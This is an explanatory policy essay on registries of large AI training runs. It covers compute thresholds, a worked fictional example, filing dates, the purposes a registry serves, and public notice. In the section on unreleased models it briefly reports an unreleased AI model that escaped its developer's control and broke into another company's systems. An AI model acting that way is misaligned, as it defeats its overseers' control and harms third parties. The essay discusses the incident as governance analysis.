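# Registries of Large AI Training Runs: What They Are For and Who May See Them

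## Training runs, compute thresholds and registries

A registry of large AI training runs is an official record of who is training the most compute-intensive AI models and what they are using to do it. The idea borrows from older registers, in which drug makers, pesticide makers and laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens must list themselves or their products with the government. Supporters of an AI registry want the same requirement for companies that build the largest models. Some want officials to know what those companies are building, and others want the public to know as well. These two aims call for different designs, including different rules about what goes on the list and when.

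### From plan to release

The AI model behind a chatbot is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters, in a fixed arrangement. Training sets those numbers. The training software feeds the model a batch of text, split into words or fragments of words called tokens. The model predicts which token comes next, and the software measures the error and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces it. The software then repeats the process with the next batch. A training run is one continuous series of these steps, and for the largest models it lasts weeks or months.

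Much of the work comes before the main training run. The developer collects and filters data, tests ideas in small experimental runs, decides how large the model will be and reserves the chips. By the time the main run begins, the developer has a good idea of how much computation it will take. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) therefore state that providers should estimate the total before they start the main run.

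The main run, or pre-training, gives the model its general abilities. Post-training follows, and a large part of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the software rewards good results. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes this as the stage that teaches models to solve science problems, write code and act as helpful assistants. The developer then tests the model, releases it and usually follows it with several updated versions.

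According to *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, by the research group Epoch AI and policy writers at Google DeepMind, pre-training made up 90 to 99% of training compute when the EU was drafting its AI Act. By 2025, compute for reasoning training, one form of post-training, was growing about tenfold every three to five months, compared with four- to fivefold a year for pre-training. A record that covers only the main pre-training run therefore risks missing much of the compute used to train a model.

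### Counting operations

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). It is a total, not a speed. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the example of a single Nvidia A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week.

For a dense language model, meaning one that uses all its parameters on every token, a short formula gives a good approximation:

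C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The six is the approximate number of operations that training takes per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to correct the parameters takes about four more.

Take a fictional company, Marlpit, that plans a model with 500 billion parameters and wants to train it on 40 trillion tokens:

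C ≈ 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP

The European Commission also lets providers calculate compute from their hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the running time, the chips' peak speed and the share of that peak they achieve in practice. Its worked example for Nvidia's H100 chip assumes a peak of 989 trillion operations a second and a share of 50%. On those figures, Marlpit needs about 67 million chip-hours, or some 31,000 chips running continuously for ninety days. At an assumed rental price of two dollars per chip-hour, this would cost about $135 million, excluding salaries, failed attempts and post-training.

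A project of that size leaves evidence with the companies that sell or rent out the chips and supply the electricity. Heim and Koessler point out that a compute provider could confirm how much compute a developer used without disclosing the developer's proprietary details. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) estimates that only a few companies can carry out frontier runs, and only once or twice a year.

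*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compared the rules of three jurisdictions, including the EU and US, and found that all three rely on developers' own compute figures. None had an independent technical way to check that the figures were correct or that developers had disclosed every relevant run.

### Where the line falls

A compute threshold is the amount of training compute above which a duty to register or report begins. California and New York set the threshold at 10^26 operations. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations. Marlpit's run is 20% over the state threshold and twelve times the EU one.

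The European Commission accepts compute estimates with an error margin of 30%. For Marlpit, estimated at 1.2 × 10^26 operations, that means anything from 0.84 to 1.56 × 10^26. The whole range is above the EU threshold of 10^25, so the uncertainty makes no difference there. In California and New York, where the threshold is 10^26, Marlpit is only 20% above it, and an error of the same size could determine whether the run counts.

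The total also depends on which operations are counted. Suppose Marlpit had stopped at 30 trillion tokens. The main run would come to 9 × 10^25, just under the American threshold, but 2 × 10^25 of later reinforcement learning would carry the model over it, because the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning together with the original run. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, arguing that post-training compute is small and that developers and their customers repeat post-training too often for anyone to keep measuring it. That was a reasonable view in 2024, but Epoch AI's growth figures have weakened the claim that post-training compute is small.

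Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a large one, opens a wider gap. If Marlpit distils its model into one with 20 billion parameters, using 10 trillion tokens, the formula gives 1.2 × 10^24 operations, far below both thresholds. The Commission doesn't count the compute used to train the parent model. The small model may still be capable. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, an early case, which kept 97% of its parent's capabilities using about 3% of the compute.

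Supporters of thresholds mostly accept all this. Heim and Koessler defend compute as an easy first filter for models that deserve a closer look, since a developer can estimate it before the model exists and can't easily cut it without making the model weaker. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) takes a similar view with less enthusiasm, objecting that better algorithms quickly make any fixed threshold outdated and that compute doesn't reflect how widely people use a model.

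A fixed compute threshold becomes outdated in two ways. First, spending on compute grows, so more models cross the threshold. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models will have passed the EU's threshold by the end of 2028, and Epoch AI concludes that regulators must either raise such thresholds over time or cope with the larger number of models. Second, algorithms improve, so capable models can be trained with less compute and fall below the threshold. Kaplan, chief science officer at the AI company Anthropic, reported in December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some at the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called this really bad news for international agreements that depend on verifying compute.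 A registry that used 10^26 operations as its only criterion would also miss these models.

### Reports, licences and company documents

A registry is a standing official record with a defined set of entries, which filers must create and keep up to date. The first government AI registries covered algorithms rather than training runs. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) traces the earliest significant one to a 2019 mayoral order in New York City, which covered the algorithmic tools of city agencies, and China announced a national algorithm registry in 2021. Large generative models became a target in 2023. That July, *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, 2023) proposed national registries, and in October President Biden's Executive Order 14110 told companies to notify the US government of current or planned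 training above 10^26 operations. The order is no longer in force, and most schemes that are in force list developers or models rather than training runs.

Developers have to keep a registry entry accurate, but they don't have to update a one-off report. If thieves copy Marlpit's model and someone dies as a result, the New York State Legislature requires the company to report it within 72 hours. Officials would learn about that event, but not what else Marlpit is training. When a company sends no reports, they can't tell whether it has nothing to report or is withholding something. McKernon and colleagues propose that developers confirm or correct their registry entries twice a year.

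A licence is permission that an official can refuse. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* leans towards licensing, proposing that only developers who submit to oversight be authorised to train potentially risky frontier systems. McKernon and colleagues do not want registration to depend on an official's approval, because AI safety standards are still too immature for officials to enforce with confidence.

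In practice, registration can be closer to licensing than the definitions suggest. Hadfield and colleagues propose making it unlawful to use an unregistered model. From 1 January 2027, New York will bar large frontier developers from building or operating a frontier model in the state unless they have a current disclosure statement on file and have paid their share of the costs. New York's requirement is still not a licence, because no official has to approve the model first.

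Companies also publish some information voluntarily. Kaplan's article includes the curve of Anthropic's pre-training loss, which measures how well its models predict text. Companies rarely share these curves. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* adds figures on how the company divides its compute. These disclosures are useful and probably more revealing than many legal filings, but Anthropic chose which measures to publish and when, and it can stop. Readers can get the same figures for a rival only if the rival chooses to publish them.

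### What an entry is about

A registry can list developers, models, runs, computing clusters or incidents. Suppose Marlpit starts its run on 1 March in a data centre with 31,000 chips and finishes ninety days later. It then spends the summer on post-training and releases the model, Marl-1, on 1 September.

| Subject of the entry | What a reader learns | What stays out of sight |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Marlpit builds models above the line | How many, how large, and whether one is in training now |
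| Model | Marl-1 has 500 billion parameters and took 1.2 × 10^26 operations | Failed runs, and models that never get an entry because Marlpit keeps them in-house |
| Run | Marlpit began a run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations on 1 March | What the finished model can do |
| Computing cluster | Marlpit has 31,000 H100 chips at one site | Whether the chips are training a model or serving customers |
| Incident | Something went wrong with Marl-1 on a certain day | Everything, for as long as nothing goes wrong |

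Models and training runs do not correspond one to one. McKernon and colleagues note that GPT-3 was a family of eight models when OpenAI published it, that the family had grown to at least fifty by 2024, and that only some of the original eight were ever released to the public. A registry of models therefore needs a rule for when a new version becomes a new entry. The European Commission counts a model from the start of its large pre-training run and treats anything the same provider does to it afterwards as part of the same model. Under this rule, one large run is roughly equal to one model.

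Thresholds for training runs count total operations, but a cluster has a speed rather than a total, so it needs a separate threshold. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of proposals for international agreements, compares the two kinds. One proposal, by Miotti, would prohibit training runs above 10^27 operations and clusters faster than 10^19 operations per second. Marlpit's run is below the first limit, in the range where the proposal calls for licensing or monitoring. However, its chips have a combined peak of about 3 × 10^19 operations per second, so the proposal would prohibit the cluster.

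### When an entry falls due

If Marlpit has to file before training, the entry exists in February, and anyone allowed to read it has more than six months to ask questions or object before the model is released. But the entry is mostly guesswork, because there are no test results yet, the compute figure is a forecast, and the run may fail. Another drawback of early filing, according to McKernon and colleagues, is that developers would spend effort registering models they never release. The EU comes closest to this timing. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will cross the threshold, and it may know that before the run starts.

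If the duty is to file before release, Marlpit files in late August. By then it can report the actual compute and its test results, but its staff may have been using the model since June. If the company keeps the model only for internal use, it never files. McKernon and colleagues still prefer this date because release exposes a model to far more people. They concede that a model can do harm earlier, for instance if its developer loses control of it during testing or its weights leak.

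New York's definitions mix the two oddly. A company counts as a frontier developer as soon as it begins training a model above the compute threshold. If this is Marlpit's first such run and its revenue is above $500 million, its name could appear on the state's published list in March, but the list would not connect the name to a run.

The third possibility is to file after release. China's algorithm registry, as McKernon and colleagues describe it, gives providers ten days from publication, so the filing for Marl-1 would be due by 11 September. That is soon enough for an official who wants to know whom to hold responsible for a product, but too late for anyone to influence whether the training run goes ahead.

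## What a registry can be for

When to file a registry entry and which facts to include depend on how the entry will be used. Supporters of AI registries have claimed at least eight purposes for them, usually several at once.

### What the early proposals would require

Hadfield and colleagues complained that in July 2023 policymakers knew only what companies chose to disclose about their generative models, and that the companies could only guess what their rivals had. They proposed a law requiring developers to describe each model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities, in confidence, to a secure government office. Developers would keep the model itself and the data files. The requirement would start with models slightly more capable than GPT-4, which was then OpenAI's best.

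The ban on unregistered models gives the proposal its force. The ban would apply to developers and buyers, including government buyers, so customers would have a reason to ask for proof of registration. A developer that filed a deceptive description would at least lose its registration, and would then have no lawful customers.

Hadfield and colleagues expected governments to use the descriptions to identify who was responsible for a model, enforce export controls and the rules against biological weapons, and learn enough to write better rules later, perhaps including licences. They also argued that honest companies would register, so law enforcement should look more closely at any that didn't. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because a registry doesn't show who has failed to register. An official would first have to learn from chip sales, electricity use or an informant that a company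 was training a large model.

In 2024 McKernon and colleagues, including Hadfield, turned the essay into a full design with four objectives: monitoring frontier AI and its risks, enforcing regulation, developing new regulation, and building technical expertise in government. Their registry entry is much longer than the 2023 one, adding contact details, the parts of the model that outsiders can download, the hardware, the security around the model, the results of any tests the developer has run, and the developer's methods for monitoring the model after release. Business customers would have to check that a model was registered, and large ones that failed to do so would face fines proportional to their turnover.

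### Eight purposes and four questions

The four objectives are broad, and some contain more than one job. To tell the jobs apart, it helps to ask of each one who acts on the information, what they decide, which facts they need, and by what date.

| Purpose | Who acts | What they decide | Facts they need | By when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness of what developers are training | Safety and security officials | Whether to ask questions, test the model or alert other agencies | Developer, planned compute, dates, expected abilities | Before or during the run |
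| Finding the responsible party | Investigators, courts, injured people | Whom to contact, sue or order to act | Legal name, address, names of models | Before anything goes wrong |
| Enforcing existing law | Export-control officials, prosecutors | Whether someone is breaking a law already in force | Who has access, where copies are, dangerous abilities | Before access changes hands |
| Preparing new rules | Legislators, regulators | What to regulate and where to set thresholds | Comparable figures for many models over several years | In time for drafting |
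| Building expertise in government | Agency staff | How to test models and read the results | Test methods, detailed results, technical descriptions | Continuously |
| Letting buyers check a model | Companies that buy or resell access | Whether to use the model | Whether the model is on the register | Before signing a contract |
| Assurance between states | Other governments, inspectors | Whether to keep to an agreement | Large runs, locations of chips, evidence that inspectors can check | Before each run, then regularly |
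| Informing the public | Residents, reporters, researchers | Whether to object, investigate or ask for changes | That a run exists, who is behind it and what it is for | While a response can still matter |

### One model, several different entries

A registry needs little information to trace the party responsible for a model. Many countries already register companies, partly so that anyone with a grievance can find an agent who will accept legal papers, as McKernon and colleagues note. If Marl-1 harmed someone, Marlpit's legal name and address and a list of its models would be enough, even if every technical field were blank.

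A buyer needs even less information. To build on Marl-1 legally, a firm that makes hospital software only has to know that the model is registered. McKernon and colleagues suggest giving developers a digital certificate and a logo, which they at one point call a "stamp of approval", although nobody in their scheme approves anything. The logo would show the firm that Marlpit had filed its paperwork, but some customers would surely take it to mean that the model was safe.

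An official who enforces export controls needs different facts: who can use Marl-1, from which countries, and whether anyone outside Marlpit holds a copy. None of the four disclosures in the 2023 proposal covers this, though export control was one of its main arguments for a registry. McKernon and colleagues list major clients and foreign ownership only among the extras they consider less vital or less practical to share. That's sensible for a registry that helps people find companies, but for export control those extras would be the most important part of the entry.

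People who draft new rules need different information. A legislature considering whether to lower a threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 operations needs to know how many models fall between the two, who makes them and what they can do. A registry with a threshold of 10^26 has no entries for any of these models. Addresses matter little for this purpose, and anonymous figures would be enough for much of the work if every developer counted in the same way for several years.

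Agency staff who are learning to judge models need far more detail than a legislator could use. McKernon and colleagues ask for item-by-item test results where possible, because an overall score doesn't show which tasks a model failed. Even specialists with good access can find the evidence hard to interpret. METR, an independent evaluator, examined internal data on how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations. Officials without comparable skills might learn little even from excellent filings.

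The rule for new versions also creates a conflict between purposes. McKernon and colleagues would require a full new submission only when a version exceeds the best of its family by a set margin, such as 20%, in size, compute, training data or a specific dangerous ability. Otherwise, the developer would file only the version's name, which is enough to trace a company but a poor way to follow progress. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) gives figures from Kaplan's article for three versions of Claude Sonnet, 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. Their pre-training loss was almost identical, yet they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of abilities. The total rise is less than 8%, but a percentage change in an index means little because it depends on where the scale starts.

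"Informing the public" can also mean more than one thing. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs (2026) describes a bill under which the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, would set separate standards for what developers tell the agency and what they tell the public. The bill's sponsors want more openness about training data, training methods and the collection of user data. Those facts would help someone whose loan application a model has rejected, but not someone who wanted to object to a training run before it started.

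### Models below the threshold

Supporters usually mention awareness as a registry's first purpose, but events in 2026 have made it look harder to achieve, partly because of gaps in coverage. Kaplan disclosed that most Claude models released that year fell below 10^26 operations, so a threshold set there leaves them out. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, added that some were well below it, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. As backslashN noted, the figures already include post-training, so counting it would not bring these models over the threshold.

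How much this matters depends on what officials want to know. Vladimir_Nesov, replying to backslashN, pointed out that Anthropic's statement allows for its Mythos and Fable models to be above 10^26, and guessed that several versions of Opus were below it. If that guess is right, a list of models above 10^26 would show the top of Anthropic's range and omit much of the rest. That would be enough for an official who only wanted to know that Anthropic builds frontier models, but it would leave out much of what an official would need to follow how quickly models were improving or which ones people were using.

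One remedy is to cover developers rather than models. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a US advocacy group, argued for this in its May 2026 *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models*, reasoning that the abilities of today's systems come from a combination of the underlying model, the software around it and the compute. Once one large run has brought a company into the scheme, officials can ask about its smaller models too.

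But a company could stay out by keeping each run below the threshold. Americans for Responsible Innovation's blueprint for federal law, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (August 2026), covers a developer only if it has started a run of at least 10^26 operations and has also spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. At the prices assumed for Marlpit, a run of 9 × 10^25 operations costs about $100 million in chip rental. A company could do ten of those in a year, spend about $1 billion and remain outside the scheme. The blueprint would at least require the regulator to review the threshold on a fixed schedule.

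Lowering the threshold is the more obvious fix. IT之家 reports that Anthropic has recommended 10^25 since June 2026, even though McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most other developers. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes the investor David Sacks as objecting that a bill drafted by Anthropic with this threshold would eventually catch most of Silicon Valley. He has a point, since at Marlpit's prices a run of 10^25 operations needs only about $11 million of chip time, which a well-funded startup could afford. Still, his objection is strongest when crossing the threshold brings expensive duties. Filing only its name, its compute and a contact would take a startup an afternoon. A spending test could also exempt small companies without raising the compute threshold for everyone else.

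According to Radar Digital, Anthropic would rather set limits by a combination of measures: what finished models can do, whether they can evade monitoring, and how much AI contributes to building new systems. In its blueprint, Americans for Responsible Innovation also hopes for a definition based on capability eventually. Such measures would catch strong models that took little compute. But nobody can test a model before it exists, so a registry that dropped compute and used capability as its only trigger would give up early warning.

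### Models that nobody has released

In July 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model escaped the company's control and broke into systems at Hugging Face, whose website developers use to share AI models. McKernon and colleagues had recommended that developers be required to register models before public release, and judged that requiring registration earlier would take much more government capacity. A registry that followed their recommendation would have had no entry for the OpenAI model.

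The incident changed the debate about unreleased models. MINT's newsletter *AI Security and Loss of Control* (2026) lists among the responses a *TIME* essay by Garrison Lovely that called for mandatory disclosure of incidents. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and a coalition of other groups wrote to US Senate leaders that lawmakers and the public had no meaningful insight into what unreleased models could do. They asked for more examination of models before deployment, including before companies deploy them internally.

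McCandlish also said, IT之家 reports, that reliance on the 10^26 threshold had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. If so, officials would have needed both a wider scope and an earlier filing date to have an entry for the model in July. A registry with the 10^26 threshold would not have included the model even if filings were due before training, and lowering the threshold would not have produced an entry in time if filings were due at release.

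Even then, a basic entry would probably not have prevented anything. It would have given officials the model's name, its approximate compute and a person to call, which is useful after something has gone wrong, particularly if the company is slow to explain. To anticipate the problem, officials would have needed to know how OpenAI confined the model during tests and what other systems it could reach. Few lists of registry fields include those facts.

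The August blueprint partly solves this by counting internal use as deployment. Marlpit's staff start using Marl-1 in June, so a filing due "before deployment" would move from late August to June, with no other change to the rule. A model could still escape during its first tests, before anyone used it for real work and before the filing was due.

### AI's part in building new models

Officials want to know some things that a list of runs would not show, such as whether AI is greatly speeding up AI development. Developers increasingly use AI to write code, propose experiments and test the next model. If that makes progress much faster, rules based on a yearly review could be out of date before they take effect. Marlpit's entry for 1 March would look the same whether two hundred engineers designed the run or twenty engineers and several thousand AI agents did.

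In October 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that developers disclose how they use AI to develop new models. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the framework would give Washington a closer look at this use, and that the proposal came as a task force under Jay Clayton was shaping the government's relationship with developers.

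The group's August blueprint already contained a detailed scheme of this kind, which borrows from the reports that listed companies file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Developers would file every quarter, and again within four business days of discovering a material change in how far AI had automated their research. The main figures would be ones an auditor can check, such as the share of compute used by AI working on its own. Looser estimates, such as how many hours of a researcher's time the AI replaces, could only supplement them. Developers would also report how much of the AI's output a human examines and whether supervisors can step in before the company builds on it.

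Few registry proposals answer all four questions, but the one from Americans for Responsible Innovation does. The regulator would read the filings and use them to decide whether to examine the company, demand more reports or change the next set of safety standards. Those decisions determine which facts companies must file and when. Most of each filing would stay confidential. Public summaries would cover only safety, testing and oversight, and the government would publish combined figures for the whole industry.

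There's a good case that officials need this. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, finds that evidence on the automation of AI research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases from companies, and that recent transparency laws don't focus on this automation. Anthropic has volunteered figures, similar to those the blueprint would require, on how much of its research AI performs and how well it oversees AI agents. But voluntary releases may never include the most telling facts. Anthropic gave METR access to internal evidence, then redacted most of what METR had found most informative because it could help other developers move faster. Officials could still receive such facts in a confidential filing.

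### Declarations between states

A foreign government would use an entry differently from a domestic regulator. It can't fine Marlpit, and it needs permission to inspect the data centre. It also has a bigger decision to make, which is whether to keep holding back its own AI development on the assumption that a rival is doing the same.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, refer to Plan A, their earlier proposal for an international effort to control when developers build AI above a given level of ability. As backslashN summarises the reasoning, participants could safely publish advances in algorithms because someone would be monitoring every computing cluster large enough to exploit them. Declarations of training runs would suit such an agreement. A state would report the cluster, the dates and the number of operations for each large run, and inspectors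 would compare the declaration with what the chips had done.

However, a registry that covered only training runs would leave out most of the year. Marlpit's run uses its chips for ninety days, and a rival government would want to know what they did in the other nine months. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose a record that covers the whole year. AI companies would regularly disclose how they divide their compute, and an independent auditor would verify the figures. In their illustration, 64% goes to research on making models more capable and 19% to serving customers. They designed the scheme to slow companies down by moving compute out of capability research. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay runaway AI-driven progress by a year. A government that wanted reassurance about a rival could use the same figures, if it trusted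 the auditor.

Efficient training makes all of this harder, because a state could hide a smaller run more easily. Another commenter on backslashN's post, 2001zhaozhao, concluded that covert projects would be easier than Plan A had assumed, so an agreed pause couldn't last as long. Nesov was less worried. If Anthropic's Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 operations and newer methods are three times as efficient, both guesses, a copy would still need about 10^26. On the hardware assumptions used for Marlpit, though, a state could perform 10^26 operations in a year with around 6,400 H100 chips, about a fifth of Marlpit's cluster. An agreement that tracked only very large clusters could miss a cluster of that size.

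### Collecting too much or too little

A legislature that sets up a registry without saying what it is for may ask for too much or too little. If it asks for everything that sounds relevant, developers spend time on forms that nobody uses, and the government holds valuable trade secrets that could be stolen. McKernon and colleagues add that details of training techniques could help careless developers build their own models. If the legislature asks only for what companies already have available, such as a name and a compute figure, it may discover after an incident that none of this information is relevant to what went wrong.

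McKernon and colleagues try to prevent the first error with a rule that a registry should leave out any information with no clear link to its objectives. They apply it well in places. They don't ask for a full account of everything a model might do, and they argue against the unconditional quarterly updates that the US Commerce Department proposed in September 2024, because they expected these to add few safety-relevant facts. (Americans for Responsible Innovation now wants quarterly filings, which makes sense because it is trying to measure the speed of change.) But the rule is only as strict as the objectives behind it. One of their objectives is to enable new regulation as necessary, and almost any fact about a model might someday help somebody write a regulation. The optional information they list includes insurance cover and the number of employees.

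Governments may not be able to be much more precise, because they can't know in advance what they will need. Hadfield and colleagues wrote in 2023 that it remained unclear what large models could do, or enable people to do, and that some abilities arise from interactions no one can predict. Their own proposal mentions systems that might one day improve themselves, yet none of its four disclosures covers how much of the research AI does. A registry built to that design in 2023 would now have three years of entries but no record of how that share has changed, which is one of the facts officials most want.

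This is a good argument for making the form easy to change, and a weaker one for collecting everything from the start. In the blueprint from Americans for Responsible Innovation, Congress would set broad categories of disclosure, and the regulator would set the detailed fields, measurement rules and deadlines. Developers would also have to keep internal records, which officials or approved examiners could inspect if a filing gave them reason to. The government could then obtain a fact it hadn't thought to request, without holding every company's secrets in the meantime. This works only if the company recorded the fact at the time, so the rules have to require companies to record more than they file.

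## Public notice and the arguments over publishing

When officials find a gap in a filing, they can send Marlpit a question or an examiner. A teacher, a reporter or a hospital's head of computer security has no such power and knows only what Marlpit announces and what the registry publishes.

### What counts as notice

Public notice means that people outside government can learn of a training run while they can still respond to it. Someone who did not already know of the run must be able to find it, find it in time, and learn enough about it to respond.

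Some registers that look public would fail the first condition. Suppose the registry's website lets anyone type in a model's name and returns only "registered" or "not registered". A lookup like this suits the hospital-software firm that wants to build on Marl-1, because the firm already knows the name. But in March nobody outside Marlpit has heard of Marl-1, so outsiders can't look it up. They could find it on a published list, which shows every registered name to anyone who opens it.

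How early the public needs notice depends on what people want to do with it. A reporter needs a day to call the company, while a school that wants to rewrite its coursework needs months. If Marlpit's entry appears on 1 March, the school has six months before the release on 1 September, but if it appears in late August, the school has about a week. Anyone who wants to stop the run has to hear of it even earlier, because by mid-April Marlpit has used half of its $135 million of chip time, and it probably committed the money when it reserved the chips.

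People also need different amounts of detail. "Marlpit, large training run, from March" is enough for the reporter to start asking questions, but the school also needs some idea of what the model will be able to do.

### Transparency, consent and public records

Transparency is a much broader idea than notice. Anthropic's model cards and risk reports already run to hundreds of pages. Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, quotes the company's chief executive conceding that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit", and concludes that a long report may still be incomplete. Even an excellent three-hundred-page report can't help anyone prepare for a release if it is published the same day, whereas one line on a list in March, before the release, would give some readers notice.

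Public notice helps people take part in the decision about a training run, since they can't object to a run they have never heard of, but it gives them no vote. Marlpit can announce its run, receive ten thousand objections and still start on schedule. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the AI industry should police itself at all, and points out that Amodei, who wants the industry to slow down, runs the company that is winning the race. A registry wouldn't settle that question, and companies may treat having told people about a run as having their agreement.

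The law also presumes that everyone knows what is in a public record, a fiction lawyers call constructive notice. It works reasonably well for land, because a buyer has an obvious reason to search the register before paying for a house, and a court can fairly hold a careless buyer to what the search would have shown. A teacher has no similar occasion to search a list of training runs. Most people would hear of Marlpit's run only if a reporter, a union or a campaign group read the list and passed the news on. That still counts as notice, provided those readers can easily understand the list.

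### The case for telling the public

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, lists loss of control over AI systems, cyberattacks, bioterrorism and serious economic disruption among the risks, and adds that commercial competition can make them worse. Nearly everyone exposed to these risks works outside AI companies. Hadfield and colleagues argue that it is not democratically legitimate for only the companies to see what they are building, because the law obliges their executives to serve shareholders.

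This is a good argument for telling someone, but not necessarily the public. Hadfield and colleagues complain that the public can't find out who is building more powerful models, yet they propose a confidential registry and leave wider publication mostly to later policy. Elected governments keep many secrets on behalf of the people those secrets affect, and the registry's contents could arguably be among them.

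One reason to notify the public is that officials can't do all the responding themselves. No ministry can redesign every school's exams or patch every company's servers. Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, writes that governments and the public used to first hear of a powerful model from the company's blog post. Belfield (2025) argues in *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* that earlier warning would let both prepare and would make governments less likely to overreact when the model appeared.

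An entry with only a name and a date usually changes little, because people already expect better models every few months. A school doesn't need Marlpit's filing to guess that students will have better software by autumn. An entry becomes useful when the developer expects an unusual jump in capability, or an ability that calls for a particular kind of preparation, but these are the things a developer knows least about before training. Belfield accepts that even good predictions from compute and data will miss some surprises.

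The other part of the answer is that outsiders can catch a company breaking a promise only if it made the promise beforehand. Belfield suggests that developers name the groups that will test a model and say how many weeks those groups will have. Marlpit would give away almost nothing by promising an outside laboratory six weeks with Marl-1, and if the laboratory got only two, the laboratory, Marlpit's staff and any reporter they talked to could point to the promise.

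Readers can also check some figures against each other before the model exists. Marlpit's chips and dates imply the same compute as its parameters and tokens. If it declared 10 trillion tokens instead of 40 trillion, the formula would give a quarter of that compute, leaving three quarters of the chip time unexplained. Belfield would compare expected ability in the same way. Agreement between the figures doesn't prove that they are true, since a developer could invent figures that agree, but the comparison makes careless errors easier to find.

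In 2026 METR did a more demanding check of this kind. Anthropic had told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version stated this less confidently, with a central estimate just under two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

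The public statement in August gave METR something to test, but METR could test it only because Anthropic also showed METR the private version. If a registry published promises but gave nobody access to the evidence, people could catch only the breaches that happened in public.

### Who would use a notice

Belfield's list of people who could prepare starts with schools, universities, job centres and retraining providers. A college that teaches bookkeeping would benefit from knowing that a model expected to do most routine bookkeeping is due in September, when the college's next class enrols. It could change the course, or at least warn applicants. An employer could hold off signing a three-year contract for software that Marl-1 might replace. Knowing the number of operations in the training run would not help the college or the employer make these decisions.

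Security teams would want to know how good a model is expected to be at hacking. If Marlpit thinks its model will find software flaws much faster than earlier models, a hospital has a reason to install its overdue updates over the summer, before attackers can use the model. Belfield also wants government cyber agencies to have the training dates so they can protect the run from spies and saboteurs, though Marlpit could give them those dates privately.

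Researchers who test models need to plan staff and computing time. Marlpit finishes its main run at the end of May, and an evaluator that learns this in March can keep June free. Belfield expects advance notice to speed up testing in some cases, which would also benefit the developer. Environmental researchers need to know a run's compute and energy source to estimate its emissions, but they need no information about the model. At 700 watts per chip, Marlpit's run uses about 47 million kilowatt-hours before cooling and other equipment, and the emissions depend on whether the power comes from gas or a nuclear plant.

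Legislators can use a public notice to question ministers, and one did so in November. On the day Amodei announced that Anthropic was slowing down, the British MP David Reed asked the Foreign Secretary whether he had discussed with his US counterparts the company's pause and proposals to let the US government temporarily halt AI development. Reed could ask about the pause because Amodei had made it public. The minister Chris Elmore replied three days later, in UK Parliament's *USA* (2026), that the UK regularly talked to the US about AI, and cited a G7 meeting held about three weeks before the announcement. He did not say whether anyone had raised the pause. Many such notices would probably lead to similarly quick questions and vague replies.

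### Two training runs announced in public

Amodei's announcement is also evidence about how secret a start date is. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed principles for AI legislation and described steps that Anthropic was taking voluntarily. Amodei wrote that one step was to put off pretraining the company's next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the passage in full.

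People who had never heard of the run could easily find the notice, because Lotz's *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026) and ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) both reported the delay the same day. The notice also came at least a month before the run, in time for questions and objections. The passage names a month and gives the reasons for the delay, but it has no compute figure, location or forecast of what the model will do. An MP or a reporter could act on that, but a school couldn't do much with it.

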